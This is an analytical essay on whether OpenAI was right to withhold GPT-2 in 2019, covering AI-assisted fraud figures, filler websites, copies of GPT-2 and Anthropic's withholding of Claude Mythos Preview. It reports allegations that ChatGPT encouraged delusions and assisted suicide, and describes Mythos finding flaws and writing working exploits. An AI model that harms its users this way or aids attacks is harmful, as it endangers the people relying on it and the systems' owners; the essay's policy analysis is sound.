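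| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Impersonating officials | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

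These figures probably miss many cases, because a complaint counts only if the victim mentions AI. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned it, or about 0.5%. If the email researchers' 14% also held for successful attacks, about 3,500 of those complaints would have involved AI. The samples differ, since Barracuda studied emails it had caught, but a gap this large suggests that victims rarely know whether AI wrote the emails they received.

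The FBI goes too far, though, when it treats the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud as proof that many victims overlook AI. Some surely do, but much of the remaining $8 billion may have involved no AI.

*United States of Scams* (2026), a Gallup survey of 5,173 American adults, includes scams that victims never reported to the authorities. Victims had reported just 13% of the scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. Respondents said that 12% of the scams their households suffered in 2025 had involved AI or a deepfake. Only about a tenth of households had been scammed, so the 12% represents roughly 60 cases, and the victims could only guess whether AI was involved. Gallup estimated total losses to scams of all kinds at about $68 billion.

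None of these figures measures marginal risk. If AI made the frauds in the FBI's count 10% more lucrative, criminals would have stolen all but about $81 million of the $893 million without it. The long-term trend in reported losses does not suggest that AI is the cause either. Losses grew about 145% in two years, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, and then roughly doubled over the next three years.

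Language models are nevertheless likely to help fraudsters more than propagandists, because an investment scam can require long individual conversations with each victim, which makes writing a large part of the work. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. It adds that investment scammers often use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim. Automation saves less money for criminals who don't pay their workers, but it lets them talk to more people.

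In a June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described several deceptive employment schemes and a likely task scam from Cambodia. Task scams lure people with simple paid jobs. In another report that October, OpenAI described a scam network, also apparently in Cambodia, that had tried to use AI to speed up its existing work and remove errors, rather than to commit a new kind of crime.

The FBI's total includes cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities endorsing investments, and the bureau does not separate these from written messages. Victims told Gallup that the scammer had mostly used text messages, email or direct messages in 52% of cases, and phone calls in 21%. Written language is therefore still the main medium of fraud, though a fake video may first attract the victim. GPT-2 could have drafted an opening email, but it could not have kept up the conversation that followed or produced voices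 or video.

### Automated abuse

Of the harms on OpenAI's list, harassment has the weakest evidence. The FBI received 763 AI-related complaints of harassment or stalking in 2025, out of 21,557, and did not say how many involved text. Someone who gets a hundred insults from strangers cannot tell whether a program wrote them.

GPT-2 wrote well enough to be used for harassment. An insult needs no facts and has to stay coherent for only a sentence or two, and the Middlebury researchers easily produced extremist text with fine-tuned copies of the model. But people already write insults for free, and a harasser who wants to look like a crowd needs many accounts more than new wording. GPT-2 did not provide accounts.

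The more serious abuse involves images, such as the sexual pictures of real people that Kapoor and colleagues singled out. Extortion had the second-highest number of AI-related complaints in the FBI's figures, at 1,764. In its most common form, criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures, and an image generator can fake pictures they could not obtain. OpenAI mentioned synthetic images as a related danger in February 2019, but withholding a text model could not have affected them.

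### Writing for advertising money

The content Clark had in mind fills websites built to collect advertising revenue. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, began counting AI-written ones in 2023. That April it found 49, in seven languages, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. By March 2026 the total in NewsGuard's *AI Tracking Center* had reached 3,006, in 16 languages.

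According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, NewsGuard counts a site if AI wrote a significant share of its content, the site does not disclose this, and its layout gives readers the impression of ordinary journalism. The definition covers propaganda sites as well as commercial ones, so the count does not measure only content made for money.

The sixty-fold increase overstates the real growth because NewsGuard's methods improved. In 2023 its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, which would have caught only careless publishers. They now use detection software from Pangram Labs and check the results by hand. NewsGuard says the total more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Even the lower rate would add 3,600 sites in a year, more than the total so far. Either growth has recently accelerated or the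 new software is finding sites that were already there.

A count of websites also does not show how many people read them. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection about propaganda applies here too, since a site that nobody visits cannot mislead anyone. But while a propagandist needs to change someone's mind, the owner of a filler site profits whenever a page earns more from advertising than it cost to make. When pages cost almost nothing, a few visitors each may be enough. The harm is spread thinly across advertisers who pay for worthless space, readers who waste time or follow bad health advice, and honest publishers who lose visitors. Nobody has estimated it convincingly, and Clark was making a judgement when he ranked it as the most disruptive harm, at a time when NewsGuard's count was much lower.

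GPT-2 could have done some of this work. Publishers of filler do not much mind if half their articles are poor, and Solaiman and colleagues had already said that a moderately skilled programmer might build web spam tools for profit. But users had to set GPT-2 up themselves, and it could not follow an instruction to write 600 words on knee pain with five subheadings. As with the suspect journal abstracts, software that paraphrased existing text was easier to use for anyone who wanted cheap prose in 2019.

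Fake reviews were much closer to GPT-2's abilities, as OpenAI's Amazon demonstration and Adelani's experiment had shown. Yet OpenAI's February post presented the demonstration as an example of control over the model's output. The malicious uses it listed don't include reviews, unless they count as "faked content to post on social media".

### Injury to a chatbot's own users

In its list, OpenAI assumed that harm would come from people using a model against others. By 2026, some of the most serious accusations against the company concerned harm to people who had talked to its product.

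Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

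These are allegations, and even a proven case would not show how often such injuries happen or whether the person would have come to harm anyway. Rare injuries can still affect many people if a product is popular. A chatbot that seriously harmed one in 100,000 users each year would harm ten people a year if it had a million users, and 1,000 if it had 100 million.

The February post contains no hint of this, and mentions "more capable dialogue agents" only as one of four beneficial uses. The omission is understandable, because GPT-2 wandered off the subject too easily for people to confide in it. But the omission also shows the limits of treating safety as a question of releasing weights. OpenAI has never published the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, and keeping them private does not protect people who use the service as intended.

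The product *T* × *r* × *e* × *h* fits this harm poorly as well. The harm can occur without a hostile operator adopting the model. The user asks for each reply and reads it directly, without a platform in between, so *r* is close to one.

### Flaws in software

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Fake news and the other misuses on OpenAI's list were not among Anthropic's reasons.

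The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times.

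Mythos Preview could also write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to carry out an attack. Anthropic compared it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

Anthropic initially gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The same search serves both purposes, which makes the danger depend on who searches first. The Decoder's account contains no attack carried out with the model, so this is evidence of a capability and not of damage done. It is nevertheless much stronger evidence than OpenAI offered in 2019, because a flaw that crashes a real system is a specific danger that software developers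 can confirm. (Whether the two decisions are otherwise comparable is part of the dispute over withholding.)

Expert judgement on this subject soon became outdated. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws as low, which was reasonable for the models available then. GPT-2 was useless for this purpose, though a company had fine-tuned it to complete lines of computer code, a use that Solaiman and colleagues listed among its benefits. Two of the most serious concerns of 2026 thus grew out of conversation and programming, abilities that OpenAI had counted as benefits in 2019.

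### How much of this OpenAI missed

Seven years of events make it easy to find a harm missing from OpenAI's short list, which OpenAI had said might be incomplete. The list also named spam, phishing, impersonation and abuse.

| Harm | On the February 2019 list? | When it grew | Model it needed | Could GPT-2 have served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Yes | After November 2022 | One that rewrites text on request | For varied wording only |
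| Personalised phishing | Phishing in general | Shown at scale by 2026 | One that can extract facts and follow instructions | No |
| Impersonation and fraud | Impersonation, yes | Unclear; the FBI's first count is for 2025 | One that can converse, often with voice or video tools | For single messages |
| Automated abuse in text | Yes | Unclear | Almost any | Yes |
| Filler websites | No | From 2023 | One that writes passable articles to order | In part |
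| Fake reviews | Only as "faked content" | Unclear | A small fine-tuned model | Yes |
| Injury to chatbot users | No | Suits by states in 2026 | One that can sustain a conversation | No |
| Finding software flaws | No | 2026 | A very strong programmer | No |

OpenAI deserves credit for the harms it named, but little for its caveat that there might be others, since that would have fit any outcome. It failed to name filler websites, injuries to users and software flaws, although the last two required models so different from GPT-2 that leaving them out was hardly a mistake about GPT-2.

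OpenAI listed fraud and spam among the possible harms, but it can fairly be criticized for giving them too little emphasis. After the list, the February post discussed disinformation campaigns, political actors and trolling, and never returned to phishing or spam. Journalists narrowed the subject further. ITPro's *OpenAI refuses to make its AI writer open source* attributed the decision to "fake news fears", and many readers would have learned of no other reason.

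Nobody can say for certain whether OpenAI's emphasis on propaganda over fraud was wrong, because the two harms can't be compared precisely. Fraud losses have been measured in dollars, though the share caused by AI is unknown. Studies of machine-written propaganda have found that the text can be persuasive, but they have found no measurable change in an election. On this evidence, fraud looks like the larger harm. But one manipulated election could do more harm than the theft of many people's savings, so a forecaster in 2019 could reasonably have worried more about propaganda even while expecting fraud to be more common.

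OpenAI's limited attention to fraud after it started studying misuse is harder to defend. By November 2019, it had formed research partnerships with Cornell on disinformation, Middlebury on extremists, the University of Oregon on bias in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin on detecting machine-written text. None of the four partnerships covered how criminals might use GPT-2 to steal money.

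## What withholding GPT-2 changed and whether it was reasonable

OpenAI kept the full GPT-2 to itself and a few partners for 264 days in 2019, and other people spent much of that time building copies. Withholding a dangerous model does no good if the people who would misuse it can get an equivalent elsewhere. Holding a model back while someone checks whether it is dangerous can be sensible even if it turns out to be harmless.

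### The copies of 2019

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, uses interviews with OpenAI staff and several of the people who copied GPT-2 to reconstruct how quickly rivals appeared.

| Date in 2019 | Model | Made by | What other people could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Grover | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Code, smaller models and detectors; the largest model by email, and from September by download |
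| June | A copy of the full GPT-2 | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich | Code and smaller models, but never the full-size weights |
| August | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Two master's students at Brown University | The weights |
| August | Megatron, 8.3 billion parameters | NVIDIA, the chip company | Code only |
| September | CTRL, 1.6 billion parameters | Salesforce, a software company | The weights |

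The Grover team built its model to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. A user supplied a headline and a web address and Grover wrote a matching article, which made it easier to steer than GPT-2. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team didn't post the largest version online until September, but the lead author, Rowan Zellers, sent it to researchers who asked by email, and the main check on them was a Google search of their names.

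Leahy wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that his copy of GPT-2 had taken about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, plus free use of Google's computers. He promised to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. An hour's conversation with OpenAI's staff did not change his mind, but he was persuaded by Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris conceded that GPT-2 itself would do little damage, but argued that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model. Leahy accepted this in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) and kept the weights private.

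By then he also knew that the copy was poor. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* reports that GPT-2 scored 8.63 on a test of predicting words in long passages, and his copy scored 109.47. He doubted the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, though he worried that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model. His restraint is good evidence that an appeal to norms can work on one person, but it probably prevented very little harm.

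The first good copy that anyone could download came on 22 August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two students with no language-modelling experience had adapted Grover's code and trained a model with about $50,000 of computing. On most tests it scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. Salesforce's CTRL followed in September. Users could tell it what kind of text to write, such as posts in the style of Reddit's conspiracy forum, which removed one of GPT-2's main weaknesses as a propaganda tool.

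Free computing from Google made most of this possible. Grover, Leahy's copy, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on its chips. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted published work showing off those chips, which were then easier to use for such models than NVIDIA's. He also said Google had asked the students to release their model quietly. OpenAI's plan depended on restraint by other companies, but Google had a commercial reason to help people get around it.

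Shevlane called the delay a partial success and estimated that a malicious person could have downloaded something similar to the full GPT-2 after about four to seven months. If OpenGPT-2 marks that point, withholding worked for 27 weeks and did almost nothing in the last 11. A senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to publish in November.

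Even in those 27 weeks, the delay constrained only some abusers. A government could have trained its own model. Unskilled trolls would have struggled to run the full GPT-2, and they could already use the smaller versions through Adam King's website Talk to Transformer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The delay did constrain people with some programming skill and little money. But from May they had the 355-million-parameter model, whose unselected news stories Kreps and McCain's readers found only somewhat less credible than the full model's, so OpenAI denied them only a modest improvement.

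### The price of a copy since 2019

Training a model as good as GPT-2 now costs far less than it did in 2019. Clark cites a public estimate of about $50,000 for 2019, doubles it to be safe, and estimates the 2024 cost at around $250. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who publishes programs for training small language models, calculated the 2019 cost more exactly. According to his calculation, which the software developer Willison quotes on his blog, OpenAI used 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, which comes to about $43,000.

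| Date | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, OpenAI's original | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | about $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | about $40 |

The times for early March come from a copy of Karpathy's leaderboard on GitHub, and the latest from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects. The two March prices assume that the computer still cost $24 an hour, as it did in January. (A figure of $20 from 2024, which people sometimes quote, was for the smallest GPT-2.)

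These costs cover one successful run, not salaries or failed attempts. The programs have to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 standard tests, but no record involved asking readers whether the resulting model could write a convincing news story. Still, a thousandfold fall in cost is too large for these details to matter much.

Karpathy calculated in January that the price had fallen about 2.5 times a year. After *t* years, a copy that first cost $43,000 would therefore cost roughly

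$43,000 / 2.5ᵗ

On that trend, the price halves in nine months and drops below $1,000 in a little over four years. Clark concludes that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so fast. That is a strong argument against withholding GPT-2 permanently, but a weaker one against a nine-month delay, after which a copy would still have cost about $20,000. In 2019 the free computing and the students' persistence mattered more than the falling price.

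### Did withholding provoke the copying?

Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to some of the copies, because it made more people want to prove OpenAI wrong.

Several people involved gave Shevlane accounts that support this. Leahy said OpenAI had made GPT-2 "a myth", and that putting something off limits made it more enticing to a hacker. Zellers and his colleagues had asked for access to study GPT-2, but OpenAI offered them only a demonstration of one of the smaller unreleased versions, so they built Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study the model and could not get it.

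But other companies were already working toward similar models. In January 2019, a month before OpenAI's announcement, Google researchers had called "generating realistic, long articles" an exciting use of a similar system. OpenAI's staff read this and took it as a reason to hurry, since they could not set an example of caution by withholding a model once Google had matched it. Google and NVIDIA would have wanted large models running on their chips whatever OpenAI did.

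Counting copies is also a poor way to judge the decision. If OpenAI had published the full model in February, an abuser could have used the original then instead of waiting for a copy in August. Withholding could have done more harm than publishing only if it provoked someone to build a more dangerous model that would not otherwise have existed. Grover is the best candidate, because it wrote better fake news than GPT-2 and its makers started work after OpenAI limited their access. Otherwise, the copying only shortened the time for which the delay helped.

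### What the delay bought

OpenAI hoped to use the time to prepare defences. In May it published a simple detector that correctly classified 88% of texts when the machine-written ones came from the smallest GPT-2, but only 74% when they came from the full model. Guessing would give 50%. The detector it released in November was much better, but Solaiman and colleagues found that it needed about 70 words to pass 90% accuracy, and a tweet is usually shorter than that. They also tested GPT-2 itself as a detector, without further training. It was right 83% to 85% of the time on the model's ordinary output, but only 76% of the time when the text came from a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. So the detectors could struggle with short posts and fake reviews, which GPT-2 was best at writing.

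Zellers thought that withholding GPT-2 made detectors harder to build, because researchers needed the generator to learn to recognise its output. OpenAI's results partly contradict this. Its detector based on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it, did better than one based on a GPT-2 of equal capacity. The RoBERTa detector needed samples of GPT-2's output for training, but OpenAI had published those in May. Zellers's complaint is more justified for fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, since nobody could test those without the weights.

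The delay also produced research. Kreps and McCain's surveys and the Middlebury study of extremist text came from OpenAI's partnerships. Without them, the November decision would have rested on little besides OpenAI's own tests and its monitoring of web forums. In April, a member of OpenAI's policy team had warned that it was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. Yet OpenAI had only four outside partners, and far more people could have studied the model if it had found a safe way to give them access.

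The effect of withholding GPT-2 on the rest of the field is harder to assess. In March 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include the large AI companies, held a dinner about whether laboratories should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. The guests did not agree, but some companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which had trained its own version of GPT-2, announced that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 did the same, although it thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger. NVIDIA kept Megatron's weights private, and Microsoft withheld those of a 17-billion-parameter model in 2020. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity and that Microsoft was worried about the risks of generated text.

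The habit did not become a rule. CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* concedes that researchers did not agree on firm norms in 2019, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* was still arguing for them in October of that year. The Decoder reports that companies later settled on testing their models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. It quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019 that the staged release wasn't particularly useful, because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

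Any preparation the delay allowed came years before anyone documented serious misuse. Researchers exposed the fox8 network in 2023, and OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, four and a half years after releasing the full GPT-2. Those operators used newer models, so withholding GPT-2 until November 2019 could not have slowed them. The delay could have directly prevented only misuse of GPT-2 during 2019, and nobody has traced any misuse of the model in the years when it was freely available. A GPT-2 detector was also of little use by 2023. If the delay reduced harm at all, it most likely did so by making laboratories think about misuse earlier.

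### The arguments of February 2019

OpenAI could not have known most of this when it decided to withhold GPT-2, but it could have foreseen that the model would be easy to copy, because Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, worked out within a day how much that would cost.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated from the size of OpenAI's previous model that training GPT-2 in a month would take 80 graphics chips. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight chips and a computer for around $20,000. He expected replicating GPT-2 to take at least a couple of months.

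Howard welcomed that breathing space. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally warns the people affected before publishing the details, and he did not want AI laboratories to spring dangers on the public. His argument for release was that withholding the model would hinder defenders more than attackers. A foreign government could easily spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign, but the volunteers and small organisations that might help to resist one could not afford that much, and they would find it hard to understand a tool they could not try. On whether to release the model, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." He thought malicious use was certain and would come sooner if OpenAI published, but that defences would be weaker if it did not.

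His estimate of the cost was very good, and his point about governments is hard to answer. His point about defenders is weaker, since an activist with a copy of GPT-2 would have had no obvious way to use it against a network of fake accounts. Platforms were better placed to act and could afford $100,000.

An open letter in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, asked OpenAI to publish the full GPT-2 model. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued against this in the same magazine in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Some people had compared GPT-2 with Photoshop, which made pictures easy to fake without destroying trust in photographs. Zelikman answered that people rely on language far more than on pictures to communicate about the world, and that they were relying on social media for the truth more than ever before.

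Zelikman worried most about astroturfing with short, varied messages, which would lack the repeated format that had exposed many of the fake net neutrality comments. Weiss's Medicaid experiment eight months later supported this fear, but it needed only the smallest GPT-2, so it is weaker evidence for his remedy.

Zelikman expected a copy to be online within a few months, and admitted that the large organisations with most to gain could build their own. He and Howard therefore largely agreed that withholding would not prevent much misuse for long. Zelikman supported it mainly because it would give researchers and lawmakers practice in arguing about publication over a model with limited consequences, before they had to do so over a worse one. He opposed a fixed delay because he did not believe the law would catch up by any particular date, and because he thought a flat refusal would make a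 stronger impression.

### A bad outcome and a bad decision

A decision is bad if the person making it had good reason at the time to choose differently. Its outcome can be bad, or merely wasteful, through luck. For a delay, the comparison is roughly

*p* × *s* × *H* + *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that people would seriously misuse the model during the delay, *H* the harm they would do, *s* the share of that harm the delay would prevent, *L* the value of what people learn or prepare, and *C* the cost of making everyone wait.

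Suppose that someone in February 2019 saw a 5% chance of misuse that would do $100 million of damage, and thought withholding GPT-2 would prevent a fifth of that damage. The expected saving would be $1 million. If the delay cost $500,000 in lost research and applications, withholding was a good decision, even though there was a 95% chance that the misuse would not happen. If other groups could copy the model, and the delay would therefore prevent only a twentieth of the damage, the expected saving would fall to $250,000. Withholding would then be worthwhile only if what people learned from it was worth more than $250,000.

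The same formula can be used to justify any delay as a precaution, because anyone who wants a longer one can assume a larger *H*. With an *H* of $100 billion, they could justify withholding GPT-2 even if the chance of misuse were 0.01% and the delay prevented only a twentieth of it, and they could repeat the argument every month. A laboratory can publish weights next month but can never recall them once they are out. However, this is equally true every month, so it doesn't help anyone decide when to stop withholding them.

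Withholding a model is a reasonable precaution only for as long as waiting could plausibly reduce the danger, for example by allowing time to run a test or build a defence, and only if something will end the wait. OpenAI's first six months meet this standard fairly well. No good copy was available to download, partners were studying the larger models, and OpenAI had promised to discuss its policy again after six months. It then published larger versions as it found little misuse. The last 11 weeks are harder to defend because OpenGPT-2 was already available, although the better detector arrived at the end of them.

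OpenAI's reasoning in February was weaker than its conduct afterwards. It gave no estimate of any of these quantities and did not say what finding would lead it to publish. It could have used the same argument to defend keeping the weights private for five years, which would have been wrong. The actual decision was reasonable mainly because the delay was short and did little harm. The delay did set some people back, including researchers who spent months rebuilding a model that already existed, and hobbyists who might have built something useful.

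### OpenAI's later account and Brundage's reply

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the withholding of GPT-2 to beliefs the company had given up. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work) to arrive in one sudden jump. It thought it could prepare only by practising, which meant treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

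Brundage based his charge that OpenAI was rewriting history on how it had released GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump.

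Shevlane's interviews, conducted years before this dispute, support parts of both accounts. OpenAI's senior employee described an ordinary fear of misuse: people at the company had read the model's invented news stories and said things like "don't release this before the midterms" (the American elections of November 2018). He also called the decision partly symbolic. He said that AI was improving quickly, and that laboratories had to start changing their publishing habits now to be ready in five years, when it would matter much more. So OpenAI is right that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal. But the employee was describing rapid, continuing progress, and a rehearsal makes sense whether the dangerous model comes suddenly or at the end of a long series.

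But Brundage's "100%" is too strong. OpenAI did not describe a staged release until May 2019. Its current form of iterative deployment also usually depends on monitoring users and cutting off their access, which OpenAI cannot do with published weights.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), focused on the lesson OpenAI had drawn from GPT-2. Critics in 2019 had demanded the full weights immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with them. People turned out to do nothing much with them, but Mowshowitz thought the point of releasing in steps was to find that out while OpenAI could still stop. The concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight", he wrote. If OpenAI concluded that it had been foolish without understanding exactly why, he thought it would be too slow to act when a model was dangerous. He considered iterative deployment a good policy only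 if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

This is a good warning, particularly about a technology that improves quickly. If the danger doubles every six months and a company needs a year to notice harm and respond, the danger will be four times as great by the time the company acts. Mowshowitz overstates how much control OpenAI kept, because OpenAI could decline to publish the next size but could not withdraw the one it had already released. The steps in 2019 were at least small, with each version only two to three times the size of the one before. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that releasing models and learning from the results works best when changes are frequent and minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's future models would differ so little.

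### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of a false alarm

The argument resumed in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview. About two months later, it released the model to paying customers with added safeguards. Writing about the release in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, pointed out that Clark and Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement. He accused them of repeating the same tactic for seven years: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat."

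Marcus is right about the people and the incentive. Both announcements brought their companies enormous attention, and he notes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply afterwards. But the sequence of events would be the same if a company sincerely withheld a dangerous model, made it safer and then released it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had announced at the start that it planned to try out safeguards on a less capable model before making models like Mythos broadly available. Marcus also judges the decision by its outcome, arguing that the world has not ended, but withholding the model was partly meant to prevent a bad outcome.

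Willison took the opposite view in April. He agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, but wrote, "in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of danger | Hand-picked samples of text and a demonstration with product reviews | Thousands of serious flaws in real software, some with working attacks |
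| What outsiders had noticed | Many researchers saw a larger version of existing models | Maintainers of major software reported a sudden improvement in AI's ability to find flaws |
| Who had early access | Some journalists, then four research partners | 11 partners and more than 40 organisations that maintain important software |
| What they could do with the time | Study the model and warn the public | Repair the flaws |
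| Time until general release | Nine months | About two months |

The evidence for Mythos was much stronger. Besides the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a program to exploit it without human help. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, it took complete control of ten fully updated programs, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did this once. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of Linux, said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong, but that this had changed quite suddenly. His remark supports Anthropic's account of the danger, but he was speaking of AI tools in general, which suggests that other models were not far behind. Willison similarly noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws.

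GPT-2's history is a fair reason to begin with some doubt about such announcements. Suppose a sceptic thinks that only one warning in five from an AI company is justified. If hand-picked samples are 1.5 times as likely to appear when the danger is real as when it isn't, they raise the sceptic's estimate from 20% to 27%. If working attacks on real systems are ten times as likely, they raise it to 71%. The earlier false alarm affects where the sceptic starts, but not how much the new evidence should count. (It also shows a cost that OpenAI did not mention in 2019, which is that a warning with weak evidence makes the next one harder to believe.)

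Delaying Mythos could also achieve more than delaying GPT-2 could. Once a maintainer has repaired a flaw and users have installed the update, it stays repaired even if a rival releases an equally capable model the next day. In 2019 OpenAI could offer only advice to be more sceptical and a detector that worked poorly on short texts. But people have to make the repairs, and Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on reports written by AI. How much Anthropic's two-month delay helped therefore depends on how many of the flaws maintainers repaired before the release, and Marcus gives no figure.
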